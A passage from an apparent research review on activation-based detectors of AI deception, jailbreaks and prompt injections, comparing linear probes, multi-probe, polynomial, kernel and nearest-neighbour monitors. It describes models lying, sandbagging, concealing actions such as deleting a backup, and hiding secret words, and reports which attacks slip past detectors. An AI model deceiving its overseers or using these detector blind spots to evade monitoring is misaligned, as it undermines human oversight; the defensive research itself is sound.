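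They then removed further directions that only some of the datasets shared, and trained new probes on each dataset separately. These probes were still accurate on their own dataset but close to chance on the others. So the activations also contain information about truth that is specific to one domain.

In a second experiment, the researchers removed everything that a linear probe could use to detect one type of truth, then retrained probes on the other types. The retrained probes worked perfectly on their own type, transferred to some of the others and failed on the rest. If every type relied on the same single direction, the probes would have failed even on their own type. The researchers also estimated how widely the directions were shared, and those shared by three to six domains made up the largest part.

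Repeated removal can find more directions than there are separate concepts. In the earlier example of linear discriminant analysis, the class averages differed by 1 on each of two numbers, which had variances of 10 and 1. The best probe has weights of 0.1 and 1. After its direction is removed, the averages still differ by 0.9 along what remains, so a second probe would beat chance even though there was only one difference to find. The stronger part of the evidence is that some directions worked for only one dataset, and this example doesn't explain that.

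A steering experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Llama suggests that the general direction matters less to the model's behaviour than the domain-specific directions do. On 1,024 factual questions, shifting activations along the domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to a wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while shifting them along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. This fits the idea that the general direction is a sum that works for detection but that the model doesn't use. However, the effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge favours directions learned from facts.

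### Training can rearrange the types

How much the types share also depends on how developers trained the model. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. They tested probes trained on factual types of truth on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama models, but 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat model and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The Qwen models showed a similar change, but only with a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. A detector with one centre per cluster might therefore need new centres after the model's next round of training.

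Fine-tuning may also concentrate dishonesty in a single direction. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five small models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong answers. Linear probes distinguished the two versions almost perfectly. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the activations varied along effectively one direction, but in the Gemma-2 models the effective number of directions never fell below 60.

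The effective number of directions is weak evidence about deception because it describes all the variation in the activations, most of which may have nothing to do with dishonesty. A few very large activation values can also make it close to 1 whatever the text is about. In one layer, 1% of the values accounted for 99.9% of the total energy.

Probes could probably have told the two versions apart even if they hadn't differed in honesty. When Zolfaghari fine-tuned two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, probes also distinguished those with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The honesty direction also worked poorly on reworded questions, where its AUROC fell to 0.52–0.59. Training had taught the models wrong answers directly, so there is no evidence that they still represented the right ones and were hiding them.

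### Five principal components are still one direction

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, but much of the evidence fits one well. The main data came from four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, that were asked factual questions and instructed either to answer honestly or to give false answers. Logistic regression probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model.

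The same probes did much worse when the text was in one of eight other styles, such as slang, pirate talk or Shakespearean English. The mean AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest one. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four, the AUROC rose to 0.979 and 0.983. So a linear probe could detect this kind of deception in many styles once its training data included some variety.

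The case against a single direction relies partly on principal components. Kumar trained linear classifiers on the first component alone, where the data vary most, then on the first few together. The AUROCs were:

| Components used | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |

Kumar takes this to mean that one direction is not enough and that the signal is spread over several. But a linear classifier on five components still uses one direction. If the components are $u_1,\dots,u_5$ and the classifier gives them weights $v_1,\dots,v_5$, its score is

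$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} v_j\,(u_j^\top x) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5} v_j u_j\Big)^{\!\top} x = w^\top x$$

The vector $w$ is a single direction in the original activation space. An AUROC of 0.990 with five components therefore shows that one direction separates the classes very well. The low scores in the first row show only that the activations vary most along a different direction.

The direction along which deception lies need not be the first principal component. Suppose that deception shifts activations by four standard deviations along the fifth component and has no other effect. A classifier on the first component would then score 0.5 and a classifier on the first five would score 0.998, even though deception lies along one direction. When Ying and colleagues plotted their data along the highest-variance directions, the true and false statements were mixed together. Yoo and Skapars found that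 the components their probes weighted most seemed to encode surface features of the training data, while the components that transferred encoded the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly.

Showing that one direction is not enough would require a more flexible detector that beats the best linear probe on the full activations. Kumar's small neural networks scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on the original data, the same as the linear probes.

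The other argument is that probes trained on one kind of deception failed on another, even after Kumar adjusted for the choice of layer. This counts against the strong claim that training on any one kind finds a direction that works for all kinds. But as with negated statements, training on one kind could miss a shared direction that does exist.

These results may describe how a model represents being told to lie rather than lying itself. In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model answered correctly despite its instructions to lie. A probe that detected false answers could not have reached an almost perfect AUROC on those labels, so these probes must have been responding largely to the instructions.

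### Two clusters for sycophancy

One of the few results that look like clusters is about sycophancy. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, trained probes on five sycophancy datasets and five deception datasets, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, with probes transferring well within each group and poorly between them. The deception datasets showed no such clear pattern.

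The clusters group datasets rather than individual cases, so two groups might differ in format rather than in the type of sycophancy. Three of the five datasets come from the same benchmark, so grouping them by source could give the same split. The test sets were also small, with 22 to 40 sycophancy examples each. Mahadik and Skapars themselves say that the clusters might be an artefact of their method, and that deception might have clusters they did not find.

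They also had the model play honest and deceptive characters, such as a whistleblower and a spin doctor, and averaged its activations for each character. Probes that used only the three main directions in which these averages varied transferred better between most pairs of datasets than probes on the full activations. So at least some of what transfers lies in a small shared subspace. Al Zami and colleagues' result with flattering characters suggests that this subspace could reflect how a character talks.

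### How to tell clusters from surface forms

A coding agent's deceptive reports might cluster by task or format, but its honest reports would then cluster the same way. To find clusters that come from deception, researchers could pair each deceptive report with an honest one about the same task and subtract the honest report's activations from the deceptive one's. If deception is one kind with many surface forms, the differences should point roughly the same way for every task. If blunt lies and concealments are separate kinds, the differences should form two groups that point in different directions.

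The two groups could still reflect format if most concealments are in long reports. To check this, researchers could collect every type of deception in every format, train a probe on concealments in short reports, and test it on concealments in long reports and blunt lies in short ones. Better transfer to the concealments would suggest that the types are separate, while better transfer to the blunt lies would suggest that the probe had learned the format. Surface similarity predicted transfer well for Hopkins and colleagues, so better transfer to the blunt lies is likely at least some of the time.

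Researchers could also add types of deception to the training data one by one and measure the probe's AUROC on a type they always leave out. In the simple model, this AUROC rises towards a ceiling if the types share something and stays at 0.5 if they don't.

Even if deception forms real clusters, a detector may not need several centres, because one linear boundary might catch them all. A developer could test this by training a joint probe on plenty of examples of every type of deception and setting a single threshold. They could then compare its detection rate for each type with that of a probe trained only on that type, at the same false-alarm rate. If the joint probe missed most cases of concealment, for example, while the specialised probe caught them, that monitor would need more than one direction.

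## Do several probes, or nonlinear ones, detect deception better than one?

If one linear probe misses some types of deception that specialised probes catch, a developer could run several linear probes, each trained on a different type, or replace the flat boundary with a curved one. Researchers have tried both, but mostly on different data, and they have tested curved detectors mainly on harmful requests.

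### Sixteen probes trained on the same facts

Natarajan and colleagues started from Apollo's method of contrasting honest and deceptive system prompts, keeping the factual statements the same but changing the prompts. They took 16 types of deception, such as white lies, bluffs, concealment and forgery, from a 1991 taxonomy of human deception and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a pair of prompts for each. In the concealment pair, one prompt told the model to be open about the basis for its claims, and the other told it to hide how it knew things and leave out relevant context.

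They had good reason to concentrate on the prompts. In an earlier round, they trained 2,000 probes that varied in prompts, facts, layers and choice of token. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and each of the other three factors explained less than 3%.

The 16 probes read one layer of Gemma 2 9B. The researchers tested them on ten sets of the model's own responses, five of them from MASK, a benchmark that gives models an incentive to lie. The table shows five of the ten results and the mean.

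| Test | AUROC, Apollo's prompts | AUROC, best of the 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, standing by an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The researchers also chose one probe to use everywhere, based on 50 labelled responses from each of three tests. Its mean AUROC was 0.721, so a better general-purpose prompt produced less than a third of the gain.

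Changing a probe's prompt can prevent a false positive, as one MASK scenario shows. The model plays a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The probe with Apollo's prompts flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the first probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

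### Picking the winner afterwards

The mean of 0.797 is an upper limit, because the researchers picked the best probe for each test using that test's own results. Picking this way produces some gain by luck alone. If 16 probes all had a true AUROC of 0.70, made independent errors, and were tested on 100 honest and 100 deceptive responses, the highest of their 16 scores would average about 0.765. Real probes make similar errors on the same responses, so the gain from luck should be smaller, and it can't explain a gain as large as the 0.323 on known facts.

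To check how stable the choice was, the researchers split each test in half, picked the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. So the choice carries over to new cases of the same kind, but choosing the probe required labelled examples of that kind.

A developer who has those labels can do much better by training on them. Probes trained on part of each test set reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on the rest of it in nine of the ten tests, so a flat boundary was enough for almost every individual set. Choosing among 16 ready-made probes gave only about a third of the improvement that better training data could provide. Some of these near-perfect probes may have learned shortcuts that work only on their own dataset.

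One can also name the type in advance without labels from the target. Natarajan and colleagues tested this by having the model perform or avoid each of the 16 types, under prompts worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe beat the probe with Apollo's prompts on 12 of the 16 types. It ranked in the top three for eight types, compared with the three expected by chance.

Knowing the type of deception helps, but not reliably. The matching probes for evasion, hoaxes and forgery had AUROCs of 0.989 or more, but many of the other probes also did well on those types, which suggests a shared signal. The test conditions were also favorable, because the training and test deception both came from instructions to deceive in a particular way.

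The probes' scores fell into four groups, plus a fifth for control probes trained on harmless behaviour such as joking. Concealment was grouped with overt lies, evasion was grouped with exaggeration and white lies, and making up sources was in its own group. This is a reason not to give a mixture detector one centre for each human category of deception, although the correlation within the group containing concealment and overt lies averaged only 0.53.

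### Who chooses the probe?

A deployed monitor gets responses that aren't labelled with the type of deception to look for. The developer can choose one type beforehand, as Natarajan and colleagues recommend for organisations with a clear threat in mind, but the monitor may then miss other types.

Another option, proposed by Moustafa and colleagues, is to train separate probes for contexts such as role-play and safety-related questions, and use a gate to choose one for each response. The gate has to choose by context rather than by type of lie, because most responses are honest and contain no lie to classify.

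It may be hard to guess which kind of deception to train a probe on. When Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions, the best training type depended on the test and the layer, and a mixture of all three was never the best.

The third option is to run every probe and combine the scores. Averaging them only produces another linear probe, with a flat boundary like that of a probe trained jointly on all the types. But if any probe can raise the alarm on its own, two probes that point in opposite directions can catch deceptions on both sides of the honest cases, which no single linear probe can do.

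The price is false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest responses and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags an honest response is

$$1 - (1-0.01)^{16} = 14.9\%$$

To keep the total at 1%, each probe can flag only 0.063% of honest responses, or about one in 1,600. The stricter thresholds also catch less deception. The figures in the last column below hold if scores follow bell curves of equal width and each probe's own type of deception scores, on average, three standard deviations above honest responses, which gives an AUROC of 0.983.

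| Number of probes | Total false alarms if each has 1% | Rate allowed per probe for a 1% total | Share of its own type that a probe catches at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 75% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.25% | 58% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.063% | 41% |

A single joint probe with an AUROC of only 0.93 on every type would also catch 41% at a 1% false-alarm rate. Sixteen specialised probes are therefore worth running only if they are much more accurate than the joint probe.

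As the false-alarm rate is lowered, a probe's detection rate can fall faster than it would if scores followed bell curves. In *AgentDecept*, the probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-alarm rate. With bell curves, that result would imply a detection rate of about 46% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but the probe caught 18.9%.

The total false positive rate is lower when the probes' errors are correlated. If all 16 probes flagged the same honest responses, the total would stay at 1%. A developer can set a threshold without knowing how correlated the probes are, by putting their scores on a common scale, taking the highest score for each of a few thousand honest responses, and choosing the threshold that 1% of these highest scores exceed. This takes far fewer honest examples than estimating a separate rate of 0.063% for each of the 16 probes.

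### A contest that a text reader nearly won

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to detect lies told by models with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Detectors in one track could read the conversation and question the model, while those in the other could also use its activations. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that led both tracks until the last day, published an account of what worked.

Its team trained more than ten linear probes. Most were mean-difference probes, which are prototypes. Probes often did well on the development data but dropped towards chance on the contest's own datasets. After the contest, the team ran five of its linear probes on a broader collection of deception datasets. Each did very well on some datasets, but on at least one it tended to score honest responses as more deceptive than deceptive ones, by a statistically significant margin.

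EleutherAI concludes that lies are too varied for one linear probe and argues for many narrow ones. These could detect whether a reply is terse or inaccurate, or whether the model changed its answer partway through, and their outputs could be used to choose which detector handles the reply. The team didn't build this system. The team's final entry used one linear probe, and only when the conversation involved tools and a text-reading judge had found no factual claims to check.

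Most of the detection performance came from that judge, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that had no access to the activations. It first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims. Finally, it judged twice whether the reply was deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped the second time.

The judge's mean AUROC was 0.926, while the organisers' three probe baselines had means between 0.565 and 0.644. Adding the suspect model's assessment of its own reply, and occasionally the linear probe, raised the mean to 0.945. These scores come from validation sets that the team had submitted to many times, so they may be somewhat too high.

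The contest also suited a judge that could check facts, because some of the models told lies such as that Fiji is a brand of bottled water and not a country. To test how much a judge's own knowledge helps, EleutherAI built 120 conversations in which the suspect gave the same reply to every question, saying that it didn't know, although it did know the answer to half of them. Three judges still reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Predicting a lie from whether the judge itself could answer the question worked better, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

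This shortcut would not help if a coding agent deleted a backup and didn't mention it in its report, because every sentence in the report would be true. The judge would need to see what the agent did. EleutherAI expects omissions and distorted reports in long tasks to be harder to detect, but its results do not show that probes would detect them better.

### Curved boundaries

*Telling FIBS* suggests that a universal deception detector may need both more expressive probes and richer data. Part of the case for more expressive probes is a finding by Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025). In *Caught in the Act*, they repeatedly removed linear directions from a model's activations and found between 20 and nearly 100 that carried information about deception. But repeated removal can overcount concepts, so a developer can't use the number to decide how many probes to run or whether they should be nonlinear.

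One way to bend the boundary is a polynomial probe. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start with an ordinary linear probe and add higher powers:

$$f(x) = b + w^\top x + \sum_{r=1}^{R}\lambda_r\,(u_r^\top x)^2 + \dots$$

Each $u_r$ is a learned direction. Squaring removes the sign, so the probe can flag activations that lie far out on either side along $u_r$. Their probes go up to fifth powers, with 64 directions for each power. Training freezes the linear part before adding the squares, then freezes the squares before adding the cubes, and so on. A monitor can therefore stop at the linear score for clear cases and compute the higher-power terms only for doubtful ones.

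They trained the probes on almost 87,000 prompts labelled harmful or harmless. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts that a detector flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, here on a scale of 0 to 100. Across four models, the linear probes scored between 83.2 and 88.0, and the polynomial probes scored 0.04, 0.83, 1.24 and 1.35 points higher.

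The gain was larger on ToxicChat, a dataset the probes were not trained on. For one Gemma model, F1 rose from 46.3 to 57.7. The polynomial probe caught more harmful prompts (82.2% versus 78.7%) and raised fewer false alarms (8.0% versus 12.5%), so moving the linear probe's threshold could not have produced both improvements.

The polynomial probe for that model has about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear one. Oldfield and colleagues did not test it with little training data, but they expect it would need stronger penalties in that case. A hundred examples of deception might not be enough to fit it.

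Moustafa and colleagues tested a polynomial probe on unfamiliar deception, using squares only and 1,000 training examples. On Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, its mean AUROC across four tests was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. On Gemma-2-27B, the polynomial probe beat logistic regression by 0.54 to 0.49, mostly because it did better on cases where the model denies hazardous knowledge.

All four averages are close to guessing, so they are weak evidence about which boundary shape is better. Probes trained on data from each test averaged 0.93 on the Mistral model and 0.77 on the Gemma model. Those probes read the activations after a follow-up question, so the comparison isn't exact, but the training data seem to have mattered far more than the boundary's shape.

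### Stored examples with a learned distance

Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, used a detector that is much closer to the exemplar models of psychology. Their recursive feature machine is a kernel classifier that also learns how to measure distance. The similarity between $x$ and a stored example $x_i$ is

$$K_M(x,x_i) = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{1}{L}\sqrt{(x-x_i)^\top M\,(x-x_i)}\Big)$$

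This is the exponential similarity of the generalized context model, with $1/L$ as the sensitivity. If the matrix $M$ is diagonal, its diagonal entries are the attention weights. A full matrix can also stretch or shrink directions that combine many numbers.

The detector learns $M$ from the labels. It starts by treating all directions equally and fits the weights of the stored examples. Then it measures how quickly the score changes as each training activation moves in each direction, and builds a new $M$ that stretches the directions in which the score changes most. It repeats the fitting and the update of $M$ several times.

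Suppose a new report differs from a stored deceptive report by 10 in an irrelevant direction, and from a stored honest report by 3 in a relevant one. With ordinary distance, the honest report is closer. If $M$ gives the irrelevant direction a weight of 0.01, the difference of 10 counts as 1, and the deceptive report is closer. Learning the distance could therefore make stored examples more useful in high dimensions.

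The table gives F1 scores, now on a scale of 0 to 1, for detectors that read the best single layer of each model. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents, and TruthGen contains true and false answers.

| Test and model | Recursive feature machine | Linear regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, Llama 8B | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.564 |
| AgentHarm, Llama 70B | 0.850 | 0.669 | 0.731 |
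| AgentHarm, Gemma 9B | 0.736 | 0.684 | 0.736 |
| ToxicChat, Llama 8B | 0.566 | 0.648 | 0.609 |
| ToxicChat, Llama 70B | 0.686 | 0.734 | 0.683 |
| ToxicChat, Gemma 9B | 0.627 | 0.672 | 0.676 |
| TruthGen, Llama 8B | 0.881 | 0.887 | 0.872 |
| TruthGen, Llama 70B | 0.909 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| TruthGen, Gemma 9B | 0.881 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The stored examples did clearly better than the linear methods on AgentHarm in the Llama models, but the better linear method scored higher on ToxicChat in all three models. On TruthGen, the stored examples and the better linear method differed by at most 0.01. The largest gain from stored examples also shrinks when linear regression uses features from all the layers of Llama 70B, which raised its AgentHarm score from 0.669 to 0.825.

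TruthGen is the closest of these tests to deception, but it isn't very close. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote many of the answers, so the detectors were reading the activations of models that had not produced those lies. The training and test answers also came from the same dataset, so the result is not evidence of how well the detectors work on unfamiliar deception.

### One stored example or the average of its neighbours?

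In *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rumbelow (2026) compared averages with stored examples more directly. Her method processes unlabelled activations one at a time. Each activation joins the region of the nearest stored activation if it is close enough; otherwise it is stored and starts a new region. The method also records the average of each region's members, so a detector can represent a region by either its stored example or its average.

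The test covered 500 ordinary concepts, such as references to debugging tools, in a small Gemma model. For each concept, Rumbelow used 144 labelled texts to choose one region, then scored new texts by how close they were to it. With 5,796 regions, the mean AUROC was 0.937 using the regions' averages and 0.832 using the stored examples. The averages also scored higher at the other four region counts tested. Mean-difference and linear probes, which learn a direction from the labels, both scored 0.946.

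So averaging neighbours worked better than relying on one, probably because it removes accidental details. An exemplar detector that sums similarities to many stored examples gets some of the same benefit, but Rumbelow did not test one.

She did apply the regions to a kind of concealment, using 21 versions of another Gemma model, each trained to hide a secret word. She looked for regions that contained activations from the trained model but none from the original. In 19 of the 21 models, at least one such region pointed to the secret word or related words. This method can help an investigator find out what a model is hiding, but the experiment didn't test whether a detector can distinguish a deceptive reply from an honest one.

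### The comparison that is missing

No published study appears to have tested nearest neighbours on deception. Moustafa and colleagues compared seven kinds of probe, none of them nearest-neighbour. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluated eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, all of them linear. Researchers have tried nearest neighbours on attacks and other harmful requests, but the main prediction, that exemplar sets catch rare types of deception that averages miss, remains untested.

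The 16 types from Natarajan and colleagues would be a good starting point. A researcher could train a mean-difference probe, logistic regression, a mixture and an exemplar detector on many examples of 15 types and zero to ten examples of the sixteenth. They could then compare what share of the sixteenth type each detector catches at the same total false-alarm rate. The exemplar detector would need testing at several sensitivities.

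## Have stored examples detected harmful requests better than averages?

Nearest-neighbour detectors have caught some kinds of harmful request almost perfectly. But the largest reported performance gap between stored examples and averages comes from a comparison where the two methods had very different training data. The same nearest-neighbour design has also detected all unfamiliar attacks in one model and none in another.

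### Harmful content, malicious intent and refusal

A detector of harmful requests might pick up several different things. Harmful content is visible in the words, as when someone asks for help with a burglary, but malicious intent may not be. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise hotel reviews, one of which contains a line telling the assistant to recommend a particular hotel. The line is harmless to read, but its author is trying to take control of the assistant. This is a prompt injection, a set of instructions hidden in material the model processes and meant to override those of its user or developer. A jailbreak is an attempt to make a model act against its safety training, often by disguising a harmful request.

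Models often refuse harmful requests, but they also refuse harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" A detector trained to predict refusals would learn the model's mistakes too.

Harmful requests also differ from deception because their harm is mostly evident from the text, so a detector can use the activations of any capable model that reads them. Whether a statement is deceptive depends on the beliefs of the model that made it, so good results on harmful requests are only indirect evidence about deception.

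### Harmless examples are not enough

Some detectors, called one-class detectors, store only harmless examples and flag any input that is far from all of them. They need no examples of attacks, so they might catch new kinds. But they can't tell an attack from an unfamiliar harmless input, so they reject too many harmless inputs.

Suppose a one-class detector flags any request more than 1.5 from its nearest harmless example. It would flag a harmless question in a new language that is 3 from the nearest harmless example and 6 from the nearest attack. A detector that compares the two distances would not, because the question is closer to the harmless example. But that detector would miss a new kind of attack that is 3 from the nearest harmless example and 4 from the nearest stored attack, which the one-class detector would catch.

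*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua et al., 2025) proposes two detectors that compare each input with both the harmful and harmless classes. Both first apply a learned projection, a small neural network that turns each activation into a shorter list of numbers and makes harmful and harmless inputs easier to tell apart. They then measure distance in different ways.

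One version measures the distance to distributions fitted to the training data. It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much the data vary in each direction:

$$d_M(x)^2 = (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

With one distribution per class, this is a prototype detector. If the classes also share the same $\Sigma$, it is linear discriminant analysis.

The other version uses stored examples. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, rebuilt it from the released code with the score

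$$s(x) = d_{40}(x,\text{benign}) - d_{40}(x,\text{malicious})$$

where $d_{40}$ is the distance to the 40th-nearest example of a class. Using the 40th neighbour makes the score less sensitive to a few wrong labels, but it also removes much of the advantage of storing rare cases. If the store held only five examples of some rare attack, the 40th-nearest malicious example would always be of another kind.

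The projection also makes it harder to tell what the stored examples contribute. In the rebuilt version, the most heavily weighted part of the training objective pushes the average harmful input away from the average harmless one. If that training succeeds, comparing new inputs with the two averages might work just as well as comparing them with stored examples. Azov and colleagues tested only the nearest-neighbour version, so we can't tell from their results which of Hua and colleagues' two distances is better.

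### A vote at every layer

SALLIE, the detector that Azov and colleagues built themselves, is simpler. It has no learned projection. It takes the activation of the input's last token at each of several neighbouring layers and finds the $k$ most similar stored activations, where $k$ is between 3 and 11. The score for a layer is the share of those neighbours that are malicious, and the final score is the average over the layers:

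$$\bar p(x) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\frac{\text{malicious neighbours at layer } l}{k}$$

The store holds 63,928 labelled inputs, of which 19,706 are jailbreaks or prompt injections. Some inputs are plain text and others include an image, because attackers can also put instructions in pictures.

Azov and colleagues tested SALLIE and the rebuilt detector on three small open models that process both text and images, giving the two detectors the same stored examples. They also rebuilt EEG-Defender, a 2024 method that compares an input with the average harmful and average harmless activation at each layer. They chose each detector's threshold on validation data so that it flagged at most 0.1% of harmless inputs. The table shows the results on test data, with a last row added for a detector that flags everything.

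| Detector | Model | F1 | Balanced accuracy | False alarms, text | False alarms, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE | Phi-3.5 | 0.87 | 0.875 | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE | Gemma-3 | 0.84 | 0.854 | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE | SmolVLM2 | 0.52 | 0.675 | 0.2% | 0% |
| Hua and colleagues, nearest neighbours | Phi-3.5 | 0.91 | 0.871 | 32% | 9% |
| Hua and colleagues, nearest neighbours | Gemma-3 | 0.81 | 0.800 | 4% | 34% |
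| Hua and colleagues, nearest neighbours | SmolVLM2 | 0.18 | 0.536 | 7% | 1% |
| EEG-Defender | Vicuna-7B | 0.56 | 0.45 | 77% | 53% |
| Flag everything | None | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |

F1 is a poor guide here because about 60% of the test inputs are attacks. A detector that flags everything would score 0.75, well above EEG-Defender's score. Hua and colleagues' method has the highest F1 in the table, 0.91 on Phi-3.5, but it also flagged about a third of harmless texts. On the same model, SALLIE had an F1 of 0.87 and flagged 3 of the 600 harmless texts. For text, SALLIE's result would be far better for a service that receives mostly harmless requests.

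The learned projection was also unstable. When Azov and colleagues trained it with three different random seeds, its F1 scores on text inputs to Gemma-3 were 0.939, 0.954 and 0.322. SALLIE has no random training step, so it gives the same result every time.

Neither detector beat GPT-4.1-Mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2025 that read the input and reached an F1 of 0.93 with almost no false alarms. GPT-4.1-Mini did worse on attacks that used images, missing 33% of jailbreaks and 23% of injections, while SALLIE on Phi-3.5 caught all 646 of these attacks.

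### An unequal contest with averages

SALLIE, which stores examples, had a balanced accuracy of 0.875, while EEG-Defender, which averages them, had 0.45. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging, because the detectors differed in many other ways. EEG-Defender used a different model, Vicuna-7B, which can't process images, so it saw only the text that came with each picture.

The training data differed even more. Azov and colleagues computed EEG-Defender's averages from the validation data, not from SALLIE's 63,928 examples. About 98% of the harmless text-only inputs in the validation data were multiple-choice exam questions, while the harmless texts in the test were passages, everyday instructions and hotel reviews. The validation data also contained no text prompt injections. These made up 600 of the 913 text attacks in the test, and SALLIE had 10,000 examples of them from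 the same dataset.

EEG-Defender flagged 77% of the harmless texts but only about 31% of the text attacks, so it did worse than random flagging. An average of exam questions represents harmless text poorly, and storing each exam question separately might not have helped much.

The same problem affected PIShield, a linear probe in the study that uses logistic regression on a single layer. Azov and colleagues also trained their version of it on the validation data. It flagged every harmless input in the test but still had an F1 of 0.70.

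A fair comparison would need no new data. Researchers could average SALLIE's stored activations for each class at the same layers, choose thresholds the same way, and test the result on the same inputs. They could also compute a separate average for each of the 14 groups of stored examples to test whether a mixture detector can replace the full set.

A single average per class may work poorly on these data because images make up 41% of the stored attacks but only 32% of the harmless examples, and activations for images and text are far apart. The difference between the class averages therefore points partly from text towards images. SALLIE's separate thresholds for text and images would correct for that shift, but they would not help if text attacks and image attacks lay in opposite directions from their harmless counterparts.

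### One source missed completely

The overall scores hide large differences between sources of attacks. The table gives the share that SALLIE missed.

| Source | Type of attack | Missed, Phi-3.5 | Missed, Gemma-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Injection in an image | 0% | 100% |
| VPI-Bench | Injection in an image | 0% | 1% |
| FigStep | Jailbreak in an image | 0% | 24% |
| StrongREJECT | Harmful request in text | 39% | 20% |
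| BoolQ | Injection in text | 20% | 17% |
| Dolly | Injection in text | 44% | 13% |
| Hotel reviews | Injection in text | 32% | 45% |

With Gemma-3, SALLIE detected nearly all of the injections from VPI-Bench but none of the 140 from Astra. Azov and colleagues had turned Astra's written prompts into images, using a layout absent from the training data. The result fits the prediction that an exemplar set classifies an unseen type of input by the labels of the stored examples it resembles. The store has thousands of harmless pictures that contain writing, and Gemma-3 may have placed the Astra images near those, but the study doesn't report their neighbours.

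Part of the difference between the models could come from the thresholds. On images, the Gemma-3 version takes 11 votes at each of 17 layers and flags an input only if about 95% of the 187 votes are malicious. The Phi-3.5 version takes 11 votes at each of 8 layers and needs only about 6% of the 88 votes to be malicious. The Gemma-3 version would therefore not flag an Astra image with nine malicious neighbours out of ten, while the Phi-3.5 version would flag one with a single malicious neighbour out of ten.

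The threshold is only part of the explanation. In another test, Azov and colleagues used the same $k$ and the same relative range of layers for every model and adjusted only the threshold. SALLIE missed 2.5% of image attacks on Phi-3.5 and 45.5% on Gemma-3, with no false alarms on either. On Gemma-4, a newer model not used to choose those settings, it missed 3.6%. So the method seems to suit some models' activations much better than others'.

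Gemma-3's activations did contain information about the Astra attacks. When Azov and colleagues averaged the activations over all tokens instead of using only the last one, SALLIE missed 24% of the attacks, down from 100%. But the same change made it flag more than 80% of harmless text inputs.

The misses on StrongREJECT may have a different cause. StrongREJECT is a set of 313 forbidden questions, and the test used 313 inputs from it, so these were probably direct requests. Many of the jailbreaks in SALLIE's store are elaborate prompts that people had shared online. A short, plainly harmful question may look more like the store's 20,000 short everyday instructions than like those jailbreaks. If so, SALLIE was better at recognizing the style of a jailbreak than the harm in a request, and its store would need plain harmful requests as well.

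SALLIE's successes show that stored examples can transfer to a new source of attacks, but the Astra result shows that they can also fail completely. None of this shows that averages would do better on unseen attacks. Sim and Park's comparison, which favoured class averages over nearest neighbours, is still the more direct evidence on that question.

### Linear probes on agents' actions

An agent can do harm without any harmful words. Suppose a user asks an agent to check an invoice, and the agent pays it. The amount and recipient are correct, but the user never authorised the payment. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety from Within*, call this unsafe tool use and distinguish it from harmful content, which a request or action expresses directly.

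To isolate unsafe tool use, the experiment used pairs of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent read and did. Both trajectories in a pair had the same messages and final action, and differed only in that one lacked some information in the description of the tool the agent called. The experiment measured the fraction of pairs in which a detector gave the unsafe version the higher score, so guessing would give 0.5.

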